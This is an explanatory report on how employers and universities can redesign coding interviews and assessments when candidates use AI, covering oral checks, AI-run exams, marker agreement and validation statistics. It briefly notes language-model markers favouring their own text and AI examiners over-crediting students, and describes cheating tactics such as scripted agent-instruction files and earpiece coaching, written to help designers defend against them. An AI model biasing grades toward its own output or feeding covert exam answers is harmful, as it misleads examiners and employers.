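Most employers still rely on an interviewer's judgment. When criteria are as vague as "sound technical decisions", two interviewers can watch the same session and reach opposite conclusions. Seldo cites estimates by Paul Sackett and colleagues that put the predictive validity of structured interviews, in which everyone faces the same questions and criteria, at 0.42, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Some of the research Romaniuk reviews includes similar advice to rate each quality separately, agree on standards beforehand and combine scores that the interviewers gave independently.

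An employer can check agreement by having two interviewers score the same recordings, but the raw agreement rate overstates how consistently they score, because some agreement happens by chance. If each passes 30% of candidates at random, they will agree 58% of the time. Agreement of 75% is therefore only about 40% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

Some employers may use software to observe and score candidates. The testing company HackerRank has an AI interviewer that lets candidates use AI to write code and assesses how they work with it. According to McMurray, it had conducted more than 500,000 interviews during testing by October 2026. An AI marker applies its standards more consistently than tired engineers do, but language models tend to favour text they generated, so Peh and colleagues advise using a marker from a different model family from the one that helped the candidates.

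Being watched also affects the score. Romaniuk cites experiments in which observation during live coding raised stress and lowered performance. Unless the job involves working under scrutiny, the effect on scores comes from something the test isn't meant to measure (construct-irrelevant variance). GitLab's proposal reduces this effect by having interviewers discuss code with candidates instead of watching them write it.

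### When the AI works faster than its user

An agent can produce more code in a few minutes than a candidate can read in the whole interview. If a careful reader manages ten lines of unfamiliar code a minute, a change of 600 lines takes an hour to check. Elicit often sees candidates skim a large change and call it good when they cannot have reviewed it. Some may be careless and others may have run out of time, but the interviewer sees the same behavior in both cases. Hume rejected a version of Anthropic's test partly because candidates would always have been catching up with the model.

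One solution is to give candidates the code at the start and mark only their review of it. Google's code comprehension round and some of Jane Street's trial rounds take a similar approach, and Elicit expected to test code review directly within months. But GitLab's experience shows that AI can also find most common faults. The faults therefore have to depend on something that isn't in the code, as the repeat orders do in the shop's task. Another solution is to cap the size of each change, which leaves candidates time to read but makes the session less like the job.

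### When candidates stage the process

If interviewers reward planning, candidates will soon rehearse it. Canva and Elicit both publish descriptions of good sessions, which is fair to applicants but also tells them what to perform. Interviewers now commonly ask how candidates use AI, too. Formation, which coaches engineers, advises them in *3 ways AI has changed FAANG interviews in 2026* (2026) to arrive with a specific story about an error they caught.

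Candidates can fake the session log just as easily. Elicit's strong candidate wrote a plan, listed a question about the specification and had an agent criticise the work. Somebody could put those steps into a reusable file of instructions and post it online. The next candidate could load the file and leave a log that looks thoughtful without having thought about the task. Peh and colleagues would call this a cheap strategy, so designers who give marks for planning should run such a file on the task and see how many of those marks it earns.

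Some behaviour is harder to stage. Candidates can't script the right response to a message they haven't seen, although an AI assistant may still handle it. They also can't rehearse explaining code that didn't exist an hour earlier, so follow-up questions with the AI switched off are a useful check on the log. These methods become less effective once a task circulates. The student who spoke to McMurray said applicants can use AI to rebuild trading firms' interview games from a friend's description and then practise on the copy.

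### When the platform supplies a weak model

Employers that provide an AI assistant often use whichever one their interview platform offers. Between September 2025 and March 2026, Formation collected 89 reports from clients who had interviewed at 69 companies. Eleven of the companies ran a coding round with AI, typically on CoderPad or CodeSignal. The available models included Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o mini, which was already a small, cheap model when it was released in 2024. The reports come from one firm's clients, so they do not show what most employers use.

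A weak model lowers a task's floor and gives candidates more mistakes to catch, but like an outdated pinned model, it may make mistakes that the assistants at work no longer make. People used to stronger tools may also trust the weak one too much at first, which is poor evidence of how they would work with their usual assistant. According to Formation, the problems in these rounds were not dramatically harder than traditional coding questions, so a candidate with a better model on a phone could probably solve many of them without using the supplied assistant.

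If candidates can choose among several models on the platform, their choice affects their score, and an applicant who picks the weakest by accident may look like a poor engineer. The employer should therefore pin one model, after asking the platform's provider how long it will remain available.

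## Checking that candidates understand what they submitted

An employer that marks the finished work and the session record still can't be sure that the candidate knows what the work does. Peh and colleagues therefore add a second measurement, in which the examiner locks the submitted work, switches off the AI and asks the candidate short questions about it. The answers count towards the skilled band, so candidates who can't explain their own work don't reach the passing standard.

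### Sending wrong work and not knowing what one sent

The marker compares each answer with the candidate's own work, even if that work is wrong. In the shop's test, Ben submitted a repair that blocks any second charge for the same amount on the same day. Suppose the examiner asks what happens when a customer buys the same gift card twice in one afternoon. If Ben says his repair blocks the second purchase, he is right about his code and gets credit for the answer, although he has already lost credit for the fault. If he says both purchases go through, he does not understand the repair he submitted.

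| | Knows what the work does | Does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Sound work | Can defend it and maintain it | Needs the AI for every later change |
| Faulty work | Misjudged what the shop needed | Sent something without reading it |

The two kinds of faulty work call for different responses. A colleague can correct the first candidate in a minute by mentioning repeat orders, but the second candidate will assure the colleague that repeat orders are fine.

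The examiner has to lock the work before asking questions, because the questions give hints. Ben would learn from a question about repeat orders that they matter, and he would fix his code if he still could.

Candidates should normally be able to see their work while they answer questions about it, since engineers don't memorise code. However, a strong programmer may be able to explain the AI's code even if they first read it during the questions. In that case, the questions measure skill at reading code, not whether the candidate checked it before submitting it.

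### How often people cannot explain work that passes

Teachers knew before ChatGPT that students could submit code they couldn't explain. *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021) studied adults taking an online introductory programming course in Finland in autumn 2020. After students submitted a small program, software tested it and a form asked them two or three questions about it. Every answer earned the same few points, right or wrong, so students had little reason to cheat or to answer carefully.

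In the first exercise, 27 of the 72 students who passed all the tests (38%) got at least one question wrong. In the second, 20 of 66 did (30%). Error rates depended heavily on how the question was worded. Only 5% of students failed to name the two parameters of their own function, but 33% could not say where those parameters got their values when they ran the function.

In the first exercise, students who passed the tests and also answered correctly went on to earn a median of 98% of the points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for those who passed but did not answer correctly. The gap was smaller in the second exercise, and chance could explain it. Students with more programming experience gave better answers, which may explain part of the link between answers and later results.

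Chatbots could not have written these programs in 2020, so a student's failure to explain a program is poor evidence that AI wrote it. A failure rate of about a third may be normal among beginners.

AI-written code is also hard for beginners to follow. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners understood it in only 52 of 160 tasks (32.5%), and did significantly worse when the code contained a bug. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao and Shihab, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar program with and without GitHub Copilot, and finishing the task did not reliably indicate understanding.

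In *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, Jenney describes interviews at an AI startup that allowed unlimited use of AI. Around 20% of candidates could not explain how their solutions worked. One had correct code but, when asked, admitted to having no idea what its first line did. Jenney does not say how many people the company interviewed, so the 20% could be a rough impression of a small group.

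### Written questions, live changes and oral defences

Short written questions are the easiest check to run. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed having software generate them from each student's code. *AutoMCQ* (Goodfellow and Fagan, 2025) uses AI to write multiple-choice questions about each submission inside an existing marking platform. Software can mark the answers, but students can pass by guessing. If a student must get at least two of three questions right and each has four options, a student who guesses every answer has about a 16% chance of passing.

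Good questions depend on details of the submitted work. For example, a candidate has to know the code to say which line of the repair prevents a retried payment from charging a customer twice, and what happens if the payment provider never replies. Anyone who has read the shop's task could explain why the double charge might happen.

In a live modification, the examiner asks for a small change instead of an explanation. The shop might ask Amara to let customers cancel a repeat order within ten minutes. If she understands her repair, she knows where the change belongs. Some people understand code but can't write more of it unaided, so the examiner could accept a description of the change and the lines it affects. There is little research on this format. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report from a workshop on computing assessment, lists live modification of homework among the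 questions its participants ran out of time to discuss.

An oral defence, or viva, lets the examiner follow up on a vague answer. *From Product to Process* (2026) suggests a five-minute conversation after a 2,500-word economics essay, about two decisions the student made in it. After a statistics assignment, the student would explain one diagnostic choice and one limitation of the model. After a team project, each member would explain one contribution, one rejected option and one limitation. These designs are worked examples that nobody has tested.

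Some universities use oral questioning to investigate misconduct. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) found that 21 of 55 university policies mention checking work orally or through evidence of how students produced it. King's College London and University College London hold vivas to check who wrote a piece of work. The Finnish results are a reason for caution, because honest students also fail to explain their work. Questioning every student as part of the mark avoids this problem, since the examiner only has to decide whether the student understands the work.

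### The assessment twins protocol

A teacher can also pair the submitted work with a separate task. *Assessment Twins* (Roe, Perkins and Giray, 2025) defines twins as two linked components that test the same learning outcomes through different kinds of evidence, close enough together that each can be checked against the other. An essay's twin might be an oral defence, a group discussion or a practical demonstration.

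Suppose an ecology course asks students to write a take-home report on whether planting hedgerows increased the number of birds on local farms. The teacher could apply the protocol as follows:

1. **Identify the vulnerabilities.** The teacher gives the task to an AI assistant, which writes a report that would pass. The report alone therefore can't show that a student is able to analyse the data.
2. **Align the outcomes.** The teacher wants students to choose a suitable method and to judge whether the data support a claim. Both tasks have to test these two outcomes. A quiz on identifying birds would be a separate test, and could not check the report.
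3. **Select complementary tasks.** Two days after handing in the report, each student has a supervised 15-minute conversation without AI. The examiner asks why the student chose the method, then shows a new chart in which a mild winter could also explain the increase in birds.
4. **Make the marking schemes depend on each other.** The report earns up to 50 marks for each outcome, but those marks count only if the student also demonstrates the outcome in the conversation.

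A student whose report earns 35 marks for method and 45 for judging evidence would normally get 80. If the student can defend the method but accepts the new chart without noticing the mild winter, the student keeps only the 35 marks for method. This rule is harsh, and a student who understands the work may still fail because of nerves, so the teacher should offer a second conversation with a different examiner before confirming the result.

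TaxProf Blog's *An Interesting Approach to Solving the AI Misuse Conundrum Regarding Take-Home Projects* (2026) recommends a later version of the paper to law teachers who don't want to give up take-home work. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that twins take resources, raise equity concerns and still need empirical validation. The protocol is a sensible way to plan an assessment, but nobody has shown that twins produce more valid marks.

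### Three trials of exams run by AI

The main obstacle to oral exams is the time they take, and several universities have tried using AI to conduct them. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) reports the largest of three recent trials, which examined 247 students in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. There were 546 sittings across three programming exercises. Students could use AI to write their code. They then had 16 minutes to type answers to three questions about specific lines, with the code on the screen, in a room with a camera but no supervisor. The difficulty of each later question depended on the previous answer.

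One AI model asked the questions, another marked the code without seeing the exam, and a third marked the exam without direct access to the code. The exam counted for 75% of the final grade and the code for 25%, so a student who scored 90 out of 100 on the code and 40 on the exam would get 52.5.

Students' exam scores were unrelated to the quality of their code (a correlation of −0.07) but correlated at 0.42 with their grade averages across the whole degree. Scores from the automatic program tests were clustered near the top. We would expect this pattern if questioning still showed what students know but their code no longer did. However, students who write clearly and stay calm in exams also tend to have high grade averages, so the 0.42 correlation does not prove that the exam measures understanding of code. Sarne and colleagues have not compared the exam marks with those of human examiners.

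*Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes a spoken final exam given by an AI in a New York University course on managing AI products. The AI examined 36 students in autumn 2025, for an average of 22 minutes each, and 37 the following spring, for an average of 30. It asked each student about their own project and then about a case from the course.

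The autumn exams had several faults that a human examiner could easily have avoided. The AI was supposed to choose among eight cases at random, but in the first week it chose the same one in six of seven exams, so students could have told each other what to expect. In 31% of the turns where it asked a question, it asked more than one. It also treated a five-second pause as a lost connection and interrupted students who were thinking. Students found its voice, cloned from a professor's conference speech, aggressive, and one wrote, "Make it less mean." By spring, ordinary code chose the cases, a calmer voice had ended the complaints, and the AI asked multiple questions in only 11% of those turns. It still interrupted students, even with a 15-second limit.

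*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) describes a trial of typed exams in an AI literacy course. Eleven students made 41 attempts, and the marks did not count towards the course. Challen and Zilles first tested the system on simulated students. They had to invent a scientific procedure for these students to discuss, because an AI playing an ignorant student sometimes showed knowledge of a real topic that the student was not supposed to have.

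### How well markers agree

Human examiners are inconsistent. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies of oral exams in medicine and related fields. Even in structured exams, which typically use set questions and marking guides, agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If these figures are the reliability of one examiner's marks, a student would need five examiners to reach 0.8 at the low end of the range, and one at the high end. Challen and Zilles cite a British clinical exam in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one in 25 pass or fail decisions.

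AI markers disagree too. The New York system had three models mark each transcript, read each other's reasons and then revise their marks. Exact agreement among all three rose from 29% to 74% of marks in autumn and from 49% to 86% in spring. The initial figures are a better measure of the models' consistency, because the revised marks are not independent. Gemini's initial marks in autumn were 3.3 points higher than Claude's on a 20-point scale. In what Ipeirotis and Rizakos describe as an informal comparison, the instructor's own marks were closest to Gemini's, though the instructor accepted most of the stricter marks after reading the evidence for them.

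In Challen and Zilles's trial, a different AI model re-marked the transcripts and gave the same grade as the original marker only 35% of the time. The original marker had given the top grade to 20 of 40 attempts, while the new one gave it to two. Most of the difference came from when the marking happened. The original marker graded during the conversation and often credited students with ideas that came from the interviewer's questions. Two AI models that read finished transcripts agreed 65% of the time. On a sample of ten, the two researchers agreed on six grades and the two models on seven.

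Tests with simulated students did not reveal this fault, and the system passed all 619 automatic checks, because no simulated student played someone who knows the subject but volunteers nothing. When the researchers added one, the system gave it the top grade. Anyone who uses an AI examiner should have a marker read the complete transcript afterwards and credit only what the student contributed.

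These exams are better suited to a pass or fail decision on a short list of points than to a fine ranking, because a few questions cover only a small part of the work. A student's result therefore depends partly on which parts the questions cover.

### Staffing a course of 300

If one examiner questions 300 students for 15 minutes each, the conversations take 75 staff hours, or 150 with two examiners in each. Scheduling and marking add more. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff gave each of 628 students two five-minute oral exams, using about 180 staff hours in total. The conversations alone would have taken 105 hours, so the total was about 70% higher. The same overhead would raise 75 hours to almost 130.

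AI examiners are cheaper than human ones, but by less than the lowest figures suggest. Typed exams cost a median of $0.27 per attempt in Challen and Zilles's trial and an average of at most $1.37 per sitting at Bar-Ilan. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a spoken exam costs $0.11 a minute at full price, or $495 for a course of 300 students. One human examiner at $25 an hour would cost $1,875. Staff must also write the exam, which took four to eight hours in New York, and review doubtful cases. The New York rule flags exams on which the marking models disagree. It selected 3% of the spring exams, which would be nine students in a course of 300, but it can't find exams that all the models marked wrongly in the same way.

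The teacher could instead question a random 20% of students, which would take 15 hours. If 90 of the 300 can't explain their work, the teacher will find about 18 of them and give the other 72 full marks. The sample would show how common the problem is to within about 10 percentage points, but not which of the unquestioned students can't explain their work.

Random checks may also deter copying, if enough students face one. Suppose a student would earn 50 marks honestly, 80 by copying, and zero if a check revealed the copying. With a 20% chance of a check, copying still earns 64 marks on average. The chance has to exceed 37.5% for honest work to earn more, which means questioning at least 113 students, or about 28 hours of conversation.

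In a course with four assignments, the teacher can question a different 75 students after each one, so that each student is questioned once and each round takes about 19 hours. The teacher should also question some randomly chosen students a second time, because otherwise students who have already been questioned know they can copy safely.

The course in *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (2026) adds oral questions only when other evidence is incomplete or inconsistent, and relies on a supervised final exam for everyone else. This saves the most time, but if staff choose whom to question by instinct, they may pick students who write better than they speak, many of whom will be working in a second language. Written criteria, such as a large gap between project and exam marks, reduce that risk.

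### Who loses in an oral exam

Oral exams reward people who speak fluently under pressure. An international student in the New York course wrote of difficulty "articulating my thoughts under pressure in English". A stammer or slow processing speed can also make answering harder. Lehtinen and colleagues found some written answers so badly phrased that they could not tell whether the student had misunderstood the code or the English. As in timed written exams, these difficulties distort the scores unless the job requires quick explanations.

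Of the students who answered the New York survey, 83% in autumn and 63% in spring found the AI-run exam more stressful than a written one. About two-thirds in each group agreed that it tested their understanding, but more than half would still have preferred a written exam. Some students with anxiety-related accommodations found the AI examiner less stressful than typical exams. The share who considered it a fair evaluator rose from 33% in autumn to 56% in spring, although complaints that different students got different questions also increased.

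Students do not trust human examiners much more. *Fairness as an Ethical Imperative in Dental Assessment* surveyed 368 German dental students, who strongly supported structured questions and clear passing criteria. A separate group of 168 students thought examiners substantially influenced grades.

Typed answers remove some of these disadvantages. At Bar-Ilan, students could take the exam in Hebrew or English and revise an explanation before sending it. The clock stopped while the AI prepared its next question, and students entitled to extra time had 19 minutes. Ipeirotis and Rizakos recommend a practice exam, adjustable pacing and a text version for students who can't use speech. They have not tested whether their marks are equally fair to different groups, so a university that adopts such a system should check this itself. Markers can also help by working from a list of required facts and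 ignoring grammar and confidence.

### Rehearsed explanations and live help

A student can ask an AI to explain the submitted work, predict the examiner's questions and write answers to memorise. Ipeirotis and Rizakos reply that a scripted answer fails after one or two follow-up questions, and that anyone who can answer arbitrary follow-ups has learned the material. This is a good argument for using the exam to make students learn, but a weaker one for using it in hiring, because a candidate who spends an evening studying one AI-written repair may understand it without being able to judge the next one.

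Examiners can reduce the time for rehearsal by asking questions as soon as they lock the work. They can also ask for a prediction or a change that a summary would not cover. Peh and colleagues warn that a low-effort strategy may work even with the AI switched off. A designer can test for this by giving a few people five minutes to study an AI summary of work they have never seen, then asking them the planned questions. If these people pass, the questions need replacing.

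Live help is a more serious problem in remote exams. An assistant can listen to the questions and feed the student answers through an earpiece, and follow-up questions don't prevent this if the assistant hears them too. If the questions are typed, the student can copy them into another chatbot. The New York students took their exams at home and had to record themselves, but Ipeirotis and Rizakos concede that neither the video nor the transcript would expose a fluent student who repeats coached answers naturally.

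A remote oral exam is therefore an open assessment, even when the student is on camera. For results that count, universities can bring students into a supervised room and still let AI ask the questions, as Challen and Zilles did in a pilot on locked-down computers. An employer can do the same during an office visit. If a candidate can't travel, a local test centre is better than a second camera, which can't show what is in the candidate's ear.

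## Testing whether a redesigned assessment works

A test can have a low AI floor, clear marking rules and a supervised oral check, and still select the wrong people. These features are reasons to expect useful scores, but a designer can only confirm that the scores are useful by comparing them with something outside the test. Few people who have redesigned tests because of AI have made this comparison.

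### From a performance to a decision

The psychometrician Michael Kane describes validation as an argument with four steps, each of which needs its own evidence. Scoring leads from what a candidate did to a mark. Generalisation leads from that mark to the marks the candidate would get on similar tasks. Extrapolation leads from there to performance in the real job, and the last step is a decision, such as whether to hire. For the online shop's debugging test, the steps look like this:

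| Step | What the shop assumes | A study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | High marks come from the applicant's skill, not the assistant's | Give the test to skilled engineers and to people told to copy, with two independent markers |
| Generalisation | Someone who repairs this fault could repair others | Give each person several tasks and measure how much their marks vary |
| Extrapolation | People with high marks do better work at the shop | Compare marks with managers' later ratings |
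| Decision | The minimum score is in the right place and fair to all groups | Have experts set the minimum, then compare equally able people from different groups |

Experts often set a minimum score with the Angoff method. Each expert estimates the chance that a barely competent candidate would pass each task. They then average their estimates for each task and add up the averages. If the averages for three tasks are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the minimum is 1.8, so a candidate needs to pass two tasks.

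Peh and colleagues apply Kane's steps to their own test and report large gaps in the evidence. Only the scoring step and the position of the passing standard have any support, and all of it comes from simulations. They know only one thing about generalisation, which is that one task per skill is too few. They took their tasks from descriptions of real work, but have not compared any candidate's result with a supervisor's judgement. No panel has set the passing standard, and nobody has checked whether the test treats groups equally.

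Peh and colleagues also looked at the commercial coding assessments that now give candidates an AI assistant, and in November 2026 reported "no published validation of them". They are developing a competing product, so they have an interest in pointing this out. Vendors may have unpublished results, but an employer choosing a test cannot check those.

*Better Together* (2025), a study of job interviews run by an AI recruiter from the company micro1, contains one of the closest published checks on a commercial product. An outside rater who had not seen the AI's ratings read 60 interview transcripts and judged which of three programming skills each candidate had shown. The rater agreed with the AI on all three skills for 54 candidates (90%). This is good evidence that the AI scored the transcripts as a person would. It does not show that the candidates could do the job, and the interviews were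 not a test in which candidates work with an AI assistant.

### What 50 hires can show

Suppose the shop hires 50 engineers with its new test and later finds a correlation of 0.3 between their scores and their managers' ratings. That would be a respectable result, similar to recent estimates for tests of general ability. The usual way to find the margin of error is to convert the correlation r to a scale on which the error is nearly normal, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), where the standard error is 1/√(n − 3):

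- A correlation of 0.3 gives z = 0.310.
- With 50 hires the standard error is 1/√47 = 0.146, so the 95% margin is 1.96 × 0.146 = 0.286.
- The interval for z runs from 0.024 to 0.595, which converts back to correlations of 0.02 to 0.53.

The test could therefore be anywhere from almost useless to better than nearly any method in the research on hiring. With 200 hires, the interval would narrow to between 0.17 and 0.42. If the true correlation is 0.3, a study of 50 hires has only a 56% chance of finding a statistically significant result, and raising that chance to 80% takes about 85 hires.

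The shop also sees results only for the people it hired. If it hires the top fifth of applicants by score, their scores will vary less than half as much as those of all applicants. A correlation of 0.3 among all applicants would then shrink to about 0.15 among the hires, and the shop would need about 370 hires for the same 80% chance of detecting it. A weak correlation among employees is therefore poor evidence that a test has failed.

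Statisticians can correct for this, but the correction also magnifies the sampling error. If the shop had observed a correlation of 0.3 among 50 hires from the top fifth, the corrected estimate would be 0.56, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.80. Analysts can also overcorrect, as in the older estimates that Romaniuk discusses.

Employers' claims that their new tests predict job performance rest on far fewer than 50 hires. Hume's published evidence for the first version of Anthropic's test was one outstanding engineer, and Canva gave no figures. One success can easily happen by chance. If scores had nothing to do with performance, the top scorer among 20 hires would still have a one in four chance of being among the five best performers in that group. Managers who know the scores may also rate high scorers more generously.

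Other claims rest on the format's resemblance to the job. In The General Partnership's *Engineering Interviews and AI's Philosophical Split*, the engineer Dan Pupius argues, without offering data, that employers can best predict applicants' performance by watching them work in conditions as near to the real job as an interview allows. A reader replied, also without data, that a manager sees a new employee work thousands of times longer than an interviewer does, so an interview that imitates the job need not predict performance as well.

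### Measured outcomes in education

Universities are better placed to run these studies because they have more candidates and can follow most of them into later exams. Even so, much of the writing on redesign reports no outcomes. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* reviewed 41 research and sector sources, of which 20 were conceptual and 11 were empirical studies. These sources were hand-picked, so the counts do not describe the whole field. The assessment twins protocol and the framework by Woodworth and colleagues are both proposals that still need outcome data. We know from survey data that 78% of computing teachers say they have changed their assessments, but not whether their marks now measure skill more accurately.

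*Assessment Validity in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) followed 1,066 students in a compulsory course on organisations and leadership at UiT The Arctic University of Norway. From 2021 to 2024, students took the exam at home and could use any resources. In 2025, in response to AI, the university moved the exam to a supervised room and barred AI, books and notes. The failure rate, previously between 3% and 6%, rose to 18.4%. Fewer students got a B or C, while the share of A grades barely changed. The researchers suggest that AI had been helping weak students pass.

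In the researchers' own data, failure rates were already low in 2021 and 2022, before students had ChatGPT, so AI cannot be the only reason so few failed at home. Losing access to their books, time pressure and exam nerves could account for much of the rise in failures, and the researchers acknowledge these differences between the formats. Each student also took only one version, so the grades do not show whether the two exams would rank the same people differently.

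Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, analysed the released marks of the 59 students in the Brown University case who took both the take-home midterm and the supervised final. The correlation between the two was 0.06. In two bodies of research from before students had modern chatbots, supervised and unsupervised scores for the same people correlated at 0.58 and 0.59. Topaz and Bahl also shuffled the final marks among the students many times and found that the real pairs were no more closely related than chance would produce. With so few students, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.3.

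They then simulated classes in which scores fell for innocent reasons, such as a harder final or more anxiety. As long as both exams measured the same proficiency, the simulations almost never looked like the real data. Copied midterm answers would explain why the two sets of scores were not linked, but so would a final that tested largely different skills. It is impossible to tell from the scores which explanation is right or which students, if any, cheated. At least 23 students with perfect midterms stayed for the final, so about half of that group left, rather than more than half as press reports suggested.

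Homework marks at another university were more closely related to exam marks, though not consistently. *Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (Wang, Xia and Ye, 2025) compared unsupervised homework with supervised finals in 11 classes at Wenzhou-Kean University in China. Class averages for homework ranged from 91 to almost 100, and the rank correlation between homework and final marks ranged from −0.18 to 0.55. Supervised midterms correlated somewhat more strongly with the final, at 0.26 to 0.72. Some classes had to hand in written working instead of typing answers into a website, which teachers often hope will discourage copying. This made little difference, probably because students can copy out a worked solution as easily as an answer.

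Wang and colleagues treat the negative correlation as a "smoking gun", but classes in that course had only 25 to 30 students, so the interval around it runs from about −0.5 to 0.2. They also have no marks from before chatbots, so they cannot show that homework used to predict exam results better.

Two larger datasets do reach back that far. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from the online mathematics platform ALEKS to compare word problems, which chatbots handled well, with graph problems, which they handled badly. After ChatGPT's release, students' time on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in unsupervised tests, but did not change in supervised ones. This is fairly strong evidence that supervision prevented the change in behaviour, because students faced the same kinds of problem in both settings.

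*Argus* (2026) describes a tool that scores homework for signs of AI use. Students with the fewest signs averaged 73.6% in exams, and those with the most averaged 42.5%. In spring 2020, before chatbots, higher scores on the tool went with slightly better exam marks. Struggling students may be more likely to turn to AI, so the newer pattern doesn't show that AI use caused the weak exam results.

### Experiments that allowed or withheld AI

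*Students' Use of Generative AI Tools in Multiple Choice Exams* reports an experiment at Georgia Tech in which 112 graduate students took two supervised multiple-choice midterms. A randomly chosen group could use AI in the first midterm, and the others could use it in the second. The software blocked copying and pasting. In the first midterm, the groups' median scores did not differ significantly. In the second, the paper's text reports a significantly higher median for the group with AI, but its table puts that group's lower quartile below the other group's. The size of the effect, and perhaps its direction, is therefore in doubt. Using AI more often or for longer did not predict better scores.

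*An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) tested an exam that teachers had redesigned with AI in mind. The 43 students took three supervised open-book exams. They could use the course's own AI assistant only in the second, which had questions that the assistant could not answer directly. The average scores were 53.5%, 52.5% and 52.3%. The paper concludes that a suitable design keeps an open-book exam valid when students have the assistant. The similar averages are encouraging, because widespread copying from the assistant would probably have raised the second one. However, the exams had different questions, so a harder second exam could have hidden the assistant's help. The averages also don't show whether the same students scored highest each time.

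A redesign can affect learning as well as measurement. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly gave or denied students AI while they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision. Students who had AI scored higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. In a trial with nearly 1,000 school mathematics pupils, cited in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, pupils with unguided access to AI did better in practice but worse in the exam. A teacher who allows AI in coursework therefore cannot assume that it will help or harm learning.

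How closely a redesigned test should agree with a supervised exam depends on what each measures. If both are meant to measure how well candidates do statistics without AI, a correlation near zero is a serious warning. If the new test measures skill with AI, it should agree only partly with an unaided exam, because the two abilities are partly separate. A better comparison would then be another supervised task in which candidates use the same assistant.

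### Whether AI narrows or widens the gaps

Several experiments have found that AI brings people's results closer together. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which AI closed about three-quarters of the productivity gap between people with more and less formal education. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI averaged 0.89 out of 1 on a coding test (standard deviation 0.12), while those without it averaged 0.69 (standard deviation 0.19). Weaker workers may also use AI more. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment at Alibaba in which the customer service agents with the lowest earlier ratings used the company's AI tool in 39.3% of cases, compared with 18.3% for those with the highest.

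A narrower spread of scores makes students harder to rank. Suppose the coding test has a reliability of 0.8 without AI, and the random error in each score stays the same when students have AI. When the standard deviation falls from 0.19 to 0.12, reliability drops to about 0.5, and the teacher would need roughly four times as many tasks to restore it to 0.8.

Other evidence suggests that AI widens the gap between weak and strong performers. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a study by Otis and colleagues in which Kenyan entrepreneurs got an AI business mentor. Weak performers did worse with it and strong performers did better, so the average did not change. Engineering managers also told The General Partnership that gaps between candidates had widened in interviews with AI, because weaker candidates lost track of the reasoning behind the code. These are impressions from an unknown number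 of interviews, and the interviewers did not compare the same candidates with and without AI.

*Verified, not generated* offers a plausible way to reconcile the two sides by looking at whether people have to judge the AI's output. Those who could not have produced an answer themselves gain the most when they can use the AI's answer as it stands, but stronger people gain more when they have to decide which advice to trust. If this is right, designers can influence the spread of scores. A task with a high AI floor will narrow the spread, while one that requires candidates to catch the assistant's mistakes should widen it again.

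A redesigned test may rank candidates differently from the old one. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) found that students with high and low grades gained about equally from using a language model, but that gains depended on how well they interacted with it. Students who started with little knowledge of the subject gained the most if they had this skill, and much less if they did not. Even when scores are well spread out, employers should therefore check what the differences reflect.

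### What happened when job applications became cheap to write

Economists have watched one hiring signal become easy to produce. Workers on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, send employers a price and a written proposal. Before AI, tailoring a proposal to the job took time, which made it a signal of the kind Spence described.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely proposals for coding jobs matched the job posts. Before language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring because it predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After AI tools spread, tailoring no longer predicted completion, and employers valued it much less.

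Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before AI and simulated what would happen if proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Better workers tended to charge more, and without informative proposals employers had little reason to pay the difference.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) used eight months of data on 5.8 million applications to study the effects of an AI proposal writer that the same site gave some members in April 2023. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52%, and the correlation between tailoring and getting a job offer became negative. The correlation with replies also weakened for proposals written without the tool, because employers could not tell which ones were AI-assisted.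 Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, and the correlation between reputation and replies rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion.

The two studies are compatible. In the months that Cui and colleagues observed, more tailored proposals still got somewhat more replies, though no longer more offers, and employers could use reputation instead. But reputation may be a poor substitute. In Galdin and Silbert's model, everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Reputation also favours people who already have a record on the site. An employer that stops trusting its skill test and turns to past jobs and famous universities could likewise end up relying on weak evidence of ability and disadvantaging newcomers, whom a good test helps most.

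### The smallest useful study for an employer

A small company can find out in about two weeks whether its test is broken, though finding out whether the test predicts performance takes longer. The online shop could recruit ten engineers whose work it trusts and ten staff from other departments who cannot program, and ask the second group to get the best result they can from the AI assistant with as little effort as possible. Everyone would do the same two tasks under real test conditions, and two markers would each score all the work without knowing who did it. At an hour per task and 15 minutes per marking, this would take about 60 hours of staff time.

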